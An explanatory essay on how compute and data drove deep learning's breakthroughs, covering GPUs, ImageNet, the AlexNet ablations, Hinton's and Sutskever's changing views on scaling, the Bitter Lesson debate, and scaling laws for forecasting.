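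Nvidia introduced its first GPU in 1999, but for years programmers could use one for anything besides graphics only by restating the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this for neural networks, and had put small two-layer networks and convolutional networks on graphics cards by 2005, with fairly modest gains in speed. Nvidia then released CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs that run on its chips. By 2009 one group had a convolutional network running about a hundred times faster than on a standard processor. That year Hinton's laboratory used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and according to Understanding AI, the quality of the results surprised him.

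In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the Swiss group of Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a graphics card to test whether deep networks needed better ideas or just more training. Plain backpropagation had a bad reputation in networks with many layers, because the correction signal shrinks exponentially as it travels back through them. Many researchers dealt with this by pre-training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before the main training. The Swiss group asked whether "all these complexifications" were necessary. They left out pre-training and weight sharing, kept a 1990s activation function, and started from ordinary random weights.

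They trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, rotating, stretching and warping them anew before every pass. As the number of weights rose from 1.3 million to 3.3, 6.7 and 12.1 million, the error on the 10,000 test digits fell from 0.49% to 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35%. Error did not depend on size alone, since a network with nine equal layers and 8.9 million weights did worse, at 0.44%, than the one with 6.7 million.

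The best network needed 114.5 hours on one graphics card. The card did the main calculations 40 times faster than a standard processor, so the same run would have taken about six months without it.

The gap between Cireşan and colleagues' 0.35% error and the previous record of 0.39% is four digits in 10,000, which could easily be chance, although they called their result significantly better. Even a tie would support their point, because a training method from the 1980s had matched far more elaborate systems once it had enough compute. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

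One recent idea in the recipe was the warping that gave the network an almost endless supply of new digits. It came from work published in 2003, in which a plain network with one layer of 800 hidden neurons reached 0.70% error. The Swiss group halved that error rate, mostly by making the network bigger and deeper.

### Someone had to build ImageNet

Distorting images was enough for digits because digits vary in fairly simple ways. A warped photograph of one dog does not show what other breeds look like. The collections of labelled photographs that researchers had before ImageNet held tens of thousands of pictures. Caltech 101 was smaller, with about 9,000 images in 101 categories, which Fei-Fei Li had checked herself over a few months.

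Fei-Fei Li had noticed that vision programs, including her own, did better with larger and more varied collections of images. She had also seen the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She made ImageNet's categories by removing verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words. Her team collected candidate pictures through image search and paid three people to look at each one, which came to at least 42 million judgements for 14 million images.

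A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea for ImageNet "way too far", and she wrote that the project kept her laboratory's finances precarious for two years. When she presented it in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a lecture. She then started the annual contest to attract attention, using a smaller set of 1,000 categories. Computers and cameras were getting cheaper throughout this period, but that would not have produced ImageNet if Li had followed her mentor's advice.

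### Taking the 2012 network apart

AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition, learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between them.

| Network | Training images | Weights | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | 7,291 | 9,760 | 3 days, one workstation |
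| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | 60,000, distorted afresh each pass | 12.1 million | 4.8 days, one GPU |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1.2 million | 60 million | 5 to 6 days, two GPUs |

The number of weights grew about 6,000-fold in 23 years, while training time stayed within a week. Krizhevsky's team wrote that the memory on their graphics cards and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the size of their network. Researchers were willing to wait about as long as before, so hardware speed largely determined how big a network they could try.

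A rough calculation suggests that training a network like AlexNet was impractical in 1998, even with the right ideas. According to Understanding AI, the graphics cards used for AlexNet were hundreds of times faster than a standard processor. If they were 200 times faster, training on a standard 2012 processor would have taken about three years. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010, which would raise the training time to about 60 years.

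The contest counted a mistake only when the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's team had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all of ImageNet. A single network without that extra training had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's.

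AlexNet also contained new or unusual ideas, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the effect of removing some of them one at a time. When only a program's first guess counts, AlexNet got 37.5% of the 2010 contest images wrong, compared with 45.7% for the best published rival.

| Feature | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Simpler activation function (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU) | A small test network trained six times more slowly |
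| Dropout | Substantial overfitting |
| Random crops and mirror images | Substantial overfitting, which would have forced a much smaller network |
| Random changes of colour and brightness | Error up by more than 1 point |
| Normalisation, which makes neighbouring detectors compete | Error up by 1.4 points |
| Overlapping pooling, a way of summarising nearby neurons | Error up by 0.4 points |
| Second GPU, and with it twice as many detectors in most layers | Error up by 1.7 points |
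| One of the middle layers | Error up by about 2 points |

Colour changes, normalisation and overlapping pooling are the three ideas with a measured effect on accuracy, and their separate gains add up to about 3 points of AlexNet's 8.2-point lead. AlexNet would probably have won without them, although removing several features together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses.

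ReLU, dropout and the random crops probably mattered more, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for them. ReLU's effect can be compared to that of faster hardware. Without its sixfold speedup, training would have taken more than a month instead of six days. A sixfold speedup is 2.6 doublings, or about four years of improvement in Nvidia's chips. The comparison is rough because the team measured the speedup on a four-layer network with much smaller images.

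Even with ImageNet, AlexNet was short of training data, and dropout and random cropping made up for the shortage. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network but only 20 times as many training images. If the number of weights stands in for capacity, the ratio of capacity to training examples (h / P in LeCun's formula) rose 50-fold, which should have widened the gap between training and test error by a factor of 7 to 50. Random cropping produced 2,048 versions of each photograph, though they overlapped heavily.

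Krizhevsky also had to write fast code for running convolutions on graphics cards. His team did not report a version of AlexNet with all of the new ideas removed at once, so their results don't show whether the methods of 1998 would have won the contest with the hardware and data of 2012. A smaller and slower network of the old kind might still have beaten its rivals, but surely by less.

### Old ideas that looked useless on small machines

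Some of the ideas in AlexNet had appeared much earlier. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) dates rectified linear units to 1969, deep convolutional networks to 1979 and a forerunner of dropout to the 1980s or 1990s. He also disputes the usual account that nobody in the 1960s could train networks with several layers, citing work by Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in 1965 and by Shun-Ichi Amari in 1967. Schmidhuber was one of the Swiss group of 2010 and admits a conflict of interest, so his judgements of who deserves credit need some caution. But if his dates are right, several of the missing ideas were in print for decades before most researchers took them up.

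Compute helps explain the delay in adopting ReLU. When Karpathy replaced the activation function of the 1989 network with ReLU and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial gain. On the larger network the AlexNet team tested, the same replacement made training six times faster. A researcher with the machines of 1989 could have tried ReLU, found it made little difference, and reasonably dropped it.

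Small experiments also made some ideas look more important than they were. In 2006, pre-training looked like the way to make deep networks work. Cireşan and colleagues trained deep networks without it in 2010, and AlexNet's team did the same in 2012, although that team still expected it to help. This history therefore fits Moravec's argument that computing power lets researchers find good methods by trial better than his claim that the methods were already known. The shortage of compute kept networks small, so researchers could not see which ideas would be useful in large ones.

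This makes it hard to divide the credit between ideas on the one hand and compute and data on the other. ReLU's share would be close to zero if measured on the 1989 network but large if measured on AlexNet. In one sense compute and data came first, because researchers could get most of the value of ReLU and dropout only when they had enough of both to train a large network.

### Other people's money

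Neural network researchers paid for very little of the hardware that revived their field. Spending by gamers financed a chip that happened to suit backpropagation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, deliberately bet on CUDA, but he had scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration in mind rather than neural networks specifically. Investors disliked the expense. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

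The data also depended on people and organizations outside the field. The labelled digits used in 1989 existed because the US Postal Service wanted machines to sort its mail. The photographs in ImageNet were on the web because people had posted them for their own purposes, and Li found people to label them through a marketplace that Amazon had built.

An approach benefits greatly when other people also buy what it needs, because the price falls whether or not anyone believes in the approach. Researchers in 2000 could have expected gamers to keep paying for faster graphics chips, but they could not have counted on CUDA or ImageNet, since each depended on a few people who went ahead against advice. In the 2017 version of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called ImageNet, Li's dataset, "the essential missing ingredient".

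### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Chips are expensive to design, so manufacturers build them for large markets, and researchers with other needs have to use the same chips. On her account, neural networks lost this lottery for decades, while standard processors were the only affordable machines, and won it when graphics cards became programmable.

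The digit results strongly support half of her argument. Plain backpropagation on a standard processor was too slow for anyone to find out whether large, deep networks worked. A 40-fold speed-up was enough to reverse the negative judgment of them, without much change to the algorithm or the task. A committee that judged the method in 2005 by its published results would therefore also have been judging the speed of the processors.

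The other half, that the winner need not be the best idea, is harder to test. Cireşan and colleagues compared their network, which ran on a graphics card, with published results from rival methods, without rerunning those methods on the same hardware. The AlexNet paper compares error rates but doesn't report how much compute the other entries used. The rivals might have closed some of the gap with equal resources. But the winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions had the same million images and gained little from them, which suggests that their methods limited them as well as their hardware.

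Hardware also influences the details of successful ideas. AlexNet's team split their network across two graphics cards and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers, because passing too much data between the cards would have slowed training. A design that needed constant exchange between all its parts would have run badly on those cards, however sound it was.

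## Did Hinton and his colleagues expect scale to rescue neural networks?

Geoffrey Hinton had been working on neural networks for forty years when he, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever blamed the long stall on too little data and computation. By his own later account, he had expected a different answer for much of that time. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2024 podcast interview with Joel Hellermark, he recalls that Sutskever, his student, kept telling him a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout" and that the field needed new ideas. He now says Sutskever was basically right. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped a lot, but he gives most of the credit to the scale of the data and computation.

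Hinton says he got this wrong because nobody around him imagined that computers would become something like a billion times faster. They expected perhaps a hundredfold increase, so they looked for clever methods to do things that larger networks later did without those methods.

On another occasion Hinton gave a rather different account, saying that he could have blamed slow computers and small datasets in the 1980s, but that it wouldn't have convinced anyone. People often misremember what they used to believe, especially after they turn out to be right, so what he said and did at the time is better evidence than either recollection.

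### Six more months

Hinton arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had recently given up on neural networks and wanted him to switch to symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a program to reason with. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said he kept promising to switch if he couldn't make his networks work within six months, and then asking for another six.

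Hinton's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which about 40 researchers shared, and roughly two megabytes more on disk. The first network he ran took hours. At four bytes each, AlexNet's 60 million weights would take up about 240 megabytes, about 120 times the disk's capacity.

But a faster machine would not have been enough, because he also lacked an algorithm. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on the limits of networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Such a network can't even compute whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. Suppose a neuron fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. For it to fire when both inputs are 0, t must be negative. For it to stay silent when only one input is 1, w₁ and w₂ must each be no greater than t. Their sum is then at most 2t, which is less than t because t is negative, so the neuron wrongly stays silent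 when both inputs are 1.

Extra neurons between the input and the output, called hidden units, solve the problem, but nobody in Edinburgh knew how to train them. When Hinton built a network in 1973 that could break a drawing task into smaller ones, he had to specify what every group of neurons should do at every step. He was right to look for an idea at that point, and in the 1980s he helped introduce the one he needed, backpropagation.

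In both interviews, Hinton recalls that people in the 1970s thought computers might become 100 or even 1,000 times faster, but not a million times. At a doubling time of 18 months, a hundredfold gain takes ten years and a thousandfold gain takes 15, so people were in effect looking one or two decades ahead. A billionfold gain takes 45 years, for example from 1972 to 2017. Moravec was already extrapolating the trend much further in 1976, so the information was available, but few people plan their research around the computers they expect in 45 years.

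### What the brain proves

Hinton persisted without good results because he had an argument that didn't depend on them. The brain is a network of fairly simple units, and it learns. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that the Nobel Prize organisation recorded in December 2024, he says that he and his colleagues had evidence all along that such networks could master difficult tasks, "because we've got a brain". Moravec used the brain to estimate how much computing intelligence requires, but Hinton took it as a reason to work on neural networks.

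The brain's existence gave Hinton a good reason to doubt the people who told him that learning everything in a neural network was hopeless. It is weaker support for any particular kind of artificial network, because it doesn't show which learning rule the brain uses, how large a network has to be, or how much of the structure evolution supplies before learning starts. It is also compatible with his critics' view that much of the knowledge had to be innate.

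Boltzmann machines are a useful test of the argument. These are networks whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their connections. Hinton developed them in the 1980s with the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski. Both were convinced that this was how the brain learned, and they agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it. Hinton now thinks the brain doesn't work that way, and told the Edinburgh interviewers that Boltzmann machines were "a great idea that never worked that well". The same existence proof had seemed to support them as strongly as it supported backpropagation.

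So evidence from the brain should raise the estimated chance that some approach in the family will work, but that increase has to be divided among many candidates. Hinton seems to accept something like this. He advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they understand why it is wrong, but adds that most such ideas are wrong.

Plenty of data didn't help much without a method either. Before Edinburgh, Hinton worked on a project that recorded the speech of children aged three to five to test Noam Chomsky's theory that language is largely innate. The team collected about 167,000 utterances, a huge number at the time, but had no idea how to analyse them.

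### A trillion connections and too few labels

The best evidence of what Hinton believed shortly before the breakthrough is the abstract of a talk he gave at Microsoft Research, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*. The abstract is undated, but it describes as recent some networks by Alex Krizhevsky that preceded AlexNet, so it dates from a few years before 2012.

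Hinton was clearly thinking about scale by then. He starts from the estimate that the human system for recognising objects has about a trillion synapses, and infers that computer vision will probably need to learn a similar number of parameters to compete. He concludes that networks must learn mostly from unlabelled examples, as the brain does.

The conclusion follows from how few labels a person could receive and how little information each one carries. A person who received one correct label every second for 80 years would get about 2.5 billion of them, or one for every 400 connections. A label that picks one of 50,000 categories carries about 16 bits, while even a tiny colour photograph contains thousands of brightness values. A network that first learns the patterns in the photographs needs labels only to name them.

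Hinton reported that two networks built this way had each learned about 100 million parameters in a few days on graphics cards, using far fewer than a million labelled examples. One used 80 million small images from the web. Their results were as good as any at the time, so he had reason to think the method was working. He also seems to have taken hardware seriously. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's interview with him on the podcast *Machine Learning* covers his early realisation that cards made for video games suited neural networks.

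AlexNet then won without learning from unlabelled images. It had 60 million weights, about 17,000 times fewer than a trillion and fewer than the networks in the talk. It needed labels, and Fei-Fei Li had supplied 1.2 million. Each label picked one of 1,000 categories, which takes about 10 bits, so the labels carried about 12 million bits for 60 million weights. By the reasoning in the abstract, that should have been far too little, but dropout and random cropping made up the difference.

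Hinton told *Wired* in 2019 that researchers had blamed their algorithms and the lack of unsupervised learning, which is learning without labels. The abstract is consistent with his account: he accepted that vision needed enormous networks but still concluded that the missing piece was a better way to learn. He was wrong about what it would take to win at image recognition, but his concern about labels was sound in the longer run. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no labels, and people probably could not have labelled enough examples to train them otherwise.

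Eight years after AlexNet, Hinton still thought deep learning needed more than scale. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said it would be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale, meaning both larger networks and more data. He compared the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, with the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human brain. He called this a thousandfold gap, though his figures give about 570. By 2024 he was giving scale most of the credit. His view had changed gradually over more than a decade, and much of the change came after larger networks had already succeeded.

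### The people who bet on size

Of the people close to Hinton, Sutskever is the clearest example of someone who expected scale to work before it did. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* calls him perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making models bigger is enough to keep improving them. Hinton's memory of what Sutskever was "always preaching" is second-hand and comes after the fact, but it is more credible because it counts against Hinton's own earlier judgement.

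Sutskever also cared about ideas, though. At their first meetings, Hinton gave him the 1986 paper on backpropagation to read. Sutskever came back and asked why Hinton didn't pass the gradient (the direction in which the weights should change) to a better optimisation method. Hinton says the group took several years to think the question through. In about 2011 the two of them and James Martens used a sophisticated optimiser and graphics cards to train a network to predict the next character in Wikipedia. It worked so well that Hinton struggled to believe it didn't understand the text, though he found it just as hard to believe that it did.

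The AlexNet paper, which Hinton and Sutskever co-wrote in 2012, when the field had only just begun to take notice, also predicted gains from scale. It says that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". But it also says that they still expected pre-training on unlabelled images to help, so the paper is consistent with both Sutskever's confidence in scale and Hinton's interest in unsupervised learning.

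Other groups held similar views. Yann LeCun's group argued in 1998 that pattern recognisers would improve by relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-written rules, and said faster machines and larger databases had helped make this possible. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues, who worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland, wrote that their record on handwritten digits had required only many layers, many neurons, many distorted images and graphics cards. Because both groups were describing results they already had, their statements are good evidence that scale had helped on digits and cheques, but weaker evidence that anyone knew how far the gains would continue.

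Danny Hillis, the founder of Thinking Machines who later described its Connection Machine as thousands of times too slow for neural networks, had bet on parallel hardware in the 1980s. Sceptics told him that Amdahl's law ruled it out. The law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits what extra processors can do:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

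Here s is the fraction of the work that must run in sequence and N is the number of processors. If s is 5%, a thousand processors make the program only about 20 times faster.

Hillis explained to Web of Stories in 2016 that the law assumes everyone runs the same problem on the larger machine, while his customers brought larger problems. If the sequential part stays the same size and the parallel part grows a thousandfold, the same thousand processors do about 950 times as much work in the same time. Neural networks fit this pattern because more examples mean more parallel work. Their need for data made them look impractical on a small machine, but it also helped make a large parallel machine worth building. In practice the processors also have to exchange data, and Moravec's program on the same machine lost most of its speed that way.

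In the same interview, Hillis said that his idea was right and that he was off by a factor of "a thousand, maybe a million". A range that wide would fit almost any date people now remember as a success.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

By 2019 the case for scale had become a general doctrine. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), observed that search and learning had overtaken hand-built knowledge. He also wanted researchers to stop building their own understanding of a problem into programs, and to supply only general methods that programs could use to discover that understanding themselves.

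Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" after the outcomes in chess, Go, speech and vision were known, and he chose those examples because of how they turned out. He doesn't discuss general methods that used more computing and still failed, so a researcher choosing an approach in advance can't use the essay to estimate how often such methods succeed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this ability would need far more computing. People also design the architecture and assemble the enormous training sets. Brooks doubted that cheap computing would keep growing as before, and wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the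 human work.

The history of digit recognition partly supports Brooks. LeCun's group shared weights across the image in 1989 because they had too few examples to do without it. By 2010 the Swiss group could leave weight sharing out and still set a record, as Sutton would predict. But the Swiss network trained on images that people had rotated and stretched in ways they knew would leave a digit readable, so human knowledge had moved from the network into the data. Each man can therefore cite the result as support, though Brooks's view is more useful for someone with a fixed budget, since built-in knowledge is a way to get by until more computing power is available.

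Even Sutton and his readers disagree about what his lesson favours. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on rivals to today's language models, treats those models as an example of the lesson at work. Sutton, however, thinks discovery requires a program to generate variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, and that a model which only imitates its training examples can't do the evaluating, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He makes exceptions for systems that add a test of success, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which can tell whether a move improves its chance of winning. So a researcher who accepted *The Bitter Lesson* could still back the wrong general method.

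### Are ideas the bottleneck again?

Sutskever has since changed his emphasis. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off, as CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* recounts. (For language models, pre-training is the long first stage of learning from text, unlike the layer-by-layer method of 2006.) Later, in the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said.

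One reason he gave was that the supply of text is finite. Another was that a further hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, he thought, but wouldn't transform everything. His most fundamental reason was that models generalise far worse than people do, since a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and doesn't make the same mistakes. He also thinks scaling became popular partly because it is a safe way for a company to spend money, since buying more computing is sure to produce something, while asking researchers to look for new ideas may produce nothing.

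Sutskever's example of a useful idea is the value function, which estimates during a task whether things are going well. In reinforcement learning for language models, a model usually learns nothing until its work is graded, which may take thousands of steps. With a good value function, it could learn from a wrong turn soon after taking it. Sutskever says that anything a model can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. On that view, such an idea saves compute, as ReLU did in AlexNet, and more hardware can partly substitute for new ideas. He doesn't think this covers everything, and regards poor generalisation as a deeper problem.

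Hinton had taken the opposite view a year earlier. He told Hellermark that models reason better as they grow and that he expected this to continue. He also had an answer to the shortage of text. When a model's reasoning shows that its first intuition was wrong, he said, the intuition can be trained to match the reasoning, much as AlphaGo improved its judgement of a position by playing out the consequences. That would give the model more training data than people have written. The two men have nearly swapped positions since the days of the "copout". Their disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because training a model on its own reasoning is itself a research idea, and Hinton had said in 2020 that people learn better than neural networks from small amounts of data.

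Other prominent researchers hold views further from Hinton's. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and LeCun said that language models would never reach it (Fortune, 2026). Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hold a very different view. All of these people have companies or research programmes that depend on the answer, so their confidence alone is weak evidence.

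Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, shows how he thinks ideas and scale fit together. In July 2026 it made a deal for access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) puts the increase in its training capacity at about tenfold and quotes Sutskever as saying he has research that deserves to be scaled. The company has no product and has given no public demonstration in two years, so outsiders can't check whether the research is good.

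Progress since Sutskever's interview gives little support to the idea that scaling has run out. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes current models as able to carry out many long, complicated tasks without human supervision. This counts more against the strongest sceptics than against Sutskever, who expected further gains. The laboratories have also been moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, so their recent results come from a change in method as well as from larger machines.

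## How can one test in advance whether more input will help?

Sutskever's bet on size and Hinton's doubts about it were both guesses about how networks would respond to more compute and data than anyone had yet. Two kinds of measurement can improve on such guesses. A researcher can hold a method fixed, vary the compute or data over the available range, and extrapolate the response curve to larger amounts. They can also make a cross-era comparison, running one decade's programs on another decade's machines to see how much of the past improvement came from hardware and how much from ideas.

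### Extending a curve from small experiments

Computer chess supplied one of the first response curves in AI. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built a custom chess machine called Belle in 1977, and by 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Belle looked at every sequence of moves to a certain depth, while rival programs tried to pick out promising moves as people do. Chess programmers count depth in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn.

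Ken Thompson made his chess computer Belle play copies of itself that differed only in how many half-moves ahead they looked. In twenty-game matches, the copy that looked three half-moves ahead scored 4 points against the one that looked four ahead, which scored 5.5 against the one that looked five ahead. Those scores correspond to gaps of about 240 and 170 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Programmers of the time expected about 250 points per half-move. In a longer series of matches, the gains were smaller than that once the programs passed about 2000 points.

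In an oral history recorded in 2005, Ken Thompson recalled working out in the early 1980s that a chess program looking 12 or 13 half-moves ahead would compete for the world title. His machine, Belle, then searched about eight. He was modest about the calculation, but it held up well. Each extra half-move multiplies the positions to examine by about six, so searching four more takes about 1,300 times the speed. Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle when it beat Kasparov in 1997. A speedup of that size takes a little over ten doublings, or 15 years if speed doubles every 18 months, which would have put a title contender in about 1995.

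A straight line would have given a worse forecast. He remembered Belle's rating as about 2300, and four more half-moves at 250 points each would have taken it to 3300, far beyond Kasparov's 2850 or so. He had noticed that the curve was flattening. Deep Blue also judged positions better than Belle did, so greater depth may not explain all of the improvement.

For programs that learn from examples, a Bell Labs group turned the idea into a procedure. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to avoid training poor classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) on a whole large database, so that they could give the computer time to better candidates. In simplified form, their method assumes that

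test error = a + b / P^α

training error = a − b / P^α

Test error can be modeled as a + b/P^α and training error as a − b/P^α, where P is the number of training examples and a, b and α are constants that depend on the method. A program with few examples overfits, so the two errors start far apart. As examples accumulate, both approach a, the error that no amount of data will remove. The two errors add up to 2a, so their average after training on a small set estimates the lowest error the method can reach.

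One test is to compare a method's training error with its test error. A wide gap is a sign that the method lacks data, while errors that are both high and nearly equal suggest that it needs a new idea. Suppose one program has a training error of 6% and a test error of 8%, and another has 1% and 9%. The first has the lower test error today, but if each program's two errors converge to their midpoint as data grows, the first will approach 7% and the second 5%. If the gaps shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, the second program will overtake the first at 2.25 times the data. These numbers are invented, and real errors do not converge so symmetrically.

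Few researchers ran such checks over a wide range. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were online while their colleagues still compared methods on a million words or fewer. They tested programs that choose which of several easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too", belongs in a sentence. The task needs no hand labeling, because well-edited text already contains the right word. The methods were still improving at a billion words, so none had been near its limit at the usual million. Much of the field had been ranking methods at a data size that was a poor guide to their eventual performance.

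### Scaling laws

Neural networks have unusually regular response curves. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured them for translation, language modelling, images and speech. In each case the error followed a power law, so every doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage. The power law does not hold at either end of the curve, which starts out flat because a network with very little data does hardly better than guessing, and flattens again near the error that no amount of data can remove. A researcher with only enough data for the first flat stretch would wrongly conclude that more data did not help, and any approach that is very short of input carries the same risk.

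Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted such curves to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) gives one law relating error to model size and dataset size, and likens machine learning without such laws to attempts at flight before anyone understood lift.

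OpenAI used a law of this kind to make a forecast. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. L is the loss, C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and report that it was highly accurate. The company was marking its own work, but the method is what an advocate of an input-limited approach needs, a forecast across a factor of at least a thousand, made before the result was in.

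Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which is an average over everything the model predicts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) distinguishes this smooth general improvement from specific behaviours, which may not be predictable from smaller models. It describes scaling laws as a way to "de-risk" investment in large models. They do reduce the risk that a bigger model will be no better, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will be able to do a particular job.

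Small experiments are also less reliable for choosing between similar designs. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) tests this on recommender models, which predict what users will want. It compares how variants of a public model, DCN-v2, ranked in small runs and at full scale. Across five ways of shrinking the experiment, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.006 and 0.467, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Fitting a statistical predictor to the small runs cut the average forecast error by 5% to 71%, but the best correlation was still only 0.515. So a curve may reliably show that a family of methods gains from more input without showing which method in the family is best.

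It is hard to judge whether the scaling laws for language models still hold. Under a power law with a small exponent, each improvement takes ten times as much input as the last, so gains would seem to level off even if the law held perfectly. Sutskever's remark that pre-training gains had levelled off is therefore compatible with the laws still holding. The reinforcement learning that laboratories now add after pre-training follows a different curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted S-shaped curves that end at a ceiling. Their curves predicted the result of a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. But the ceiling differed between training recipes, so an estimate made with one recipe may not apply to the next.

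### What a thousandfold increase buys

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for the council that funded British science, and blamed much of the field's disappointing record on the combinatorial explosion. When a program works by trying possibilities, the number of possibilities multiplies with every step of the problem. Programs that did well on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones, and a faster computer seemed to be of little use. Britain cut its funding for the field after his report.

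The effect of the explosion is easy to calculate:

extra steps = log(increase in compute) / log(cost multiplier per step)

If a program must examine six times as many positions for each extra half-move it searches, 1,000 times the compute lets it search log 1,000 / log 6, or about 3.9, half-moves deeper. A program that tries every possible key to a code does twice the work for each extra bit of key, so the same increase lets it handle keys about 10 bits longer.

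| Problem | Cost of going further | What 1,000 times the compute buys |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key to a code | 2 times per bit | 10 more bits |
| Chess by exhaustive search | About 6 times per half-move | 3.9 more half-moves |
| Go by the same kind of search | About 16 times per half-move | 2.5 more half-moves |
| Grid of a weather model | 8 times for each halving of the spacing | A grid 10 times finer |
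| Loss of a language model (Kaplan and colleagues) | 10 times for each 11% cut | A loss 29% lower |

The weather model has no combinatorial explosion, because its work grows only with the cube of its resolution. In the search problems, difficulty grows exponentially, but so does compute, so progress is steady. If compute doubles every 18 months, exhaustive search gains one half-move about every four years. Lighthill was right about the explosion, but steady progress can be enough if the goal is a known and modest number of steps away.

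In chess, the gain from more computing can be estimated. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human ratings between about 800 points for a beginner and 2882 for the best player on record. At 250 points per half-move of search, or roughly 100 per doubling of speed, programs would need about 21 doublings to cross that range, which would take 31 years. They took about 49, partly because the gains shrank as programs improved. Searching one half-move further still won more games at every step, and human opponents were not getting much better.

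Breaking a code by exhaustive search has no such intermediate rewards. Trying a millionth of the keys almost certainly yields nothing useful. A machine that can try every 56-bit key in a day needs 72 more doublings in speed to do the same for 128-bit keys, which would take 108 years at one doubling every 18 months. The response curve is flat until the search succeeds, so the only way to find out how much more computing is needed is to calculate it.

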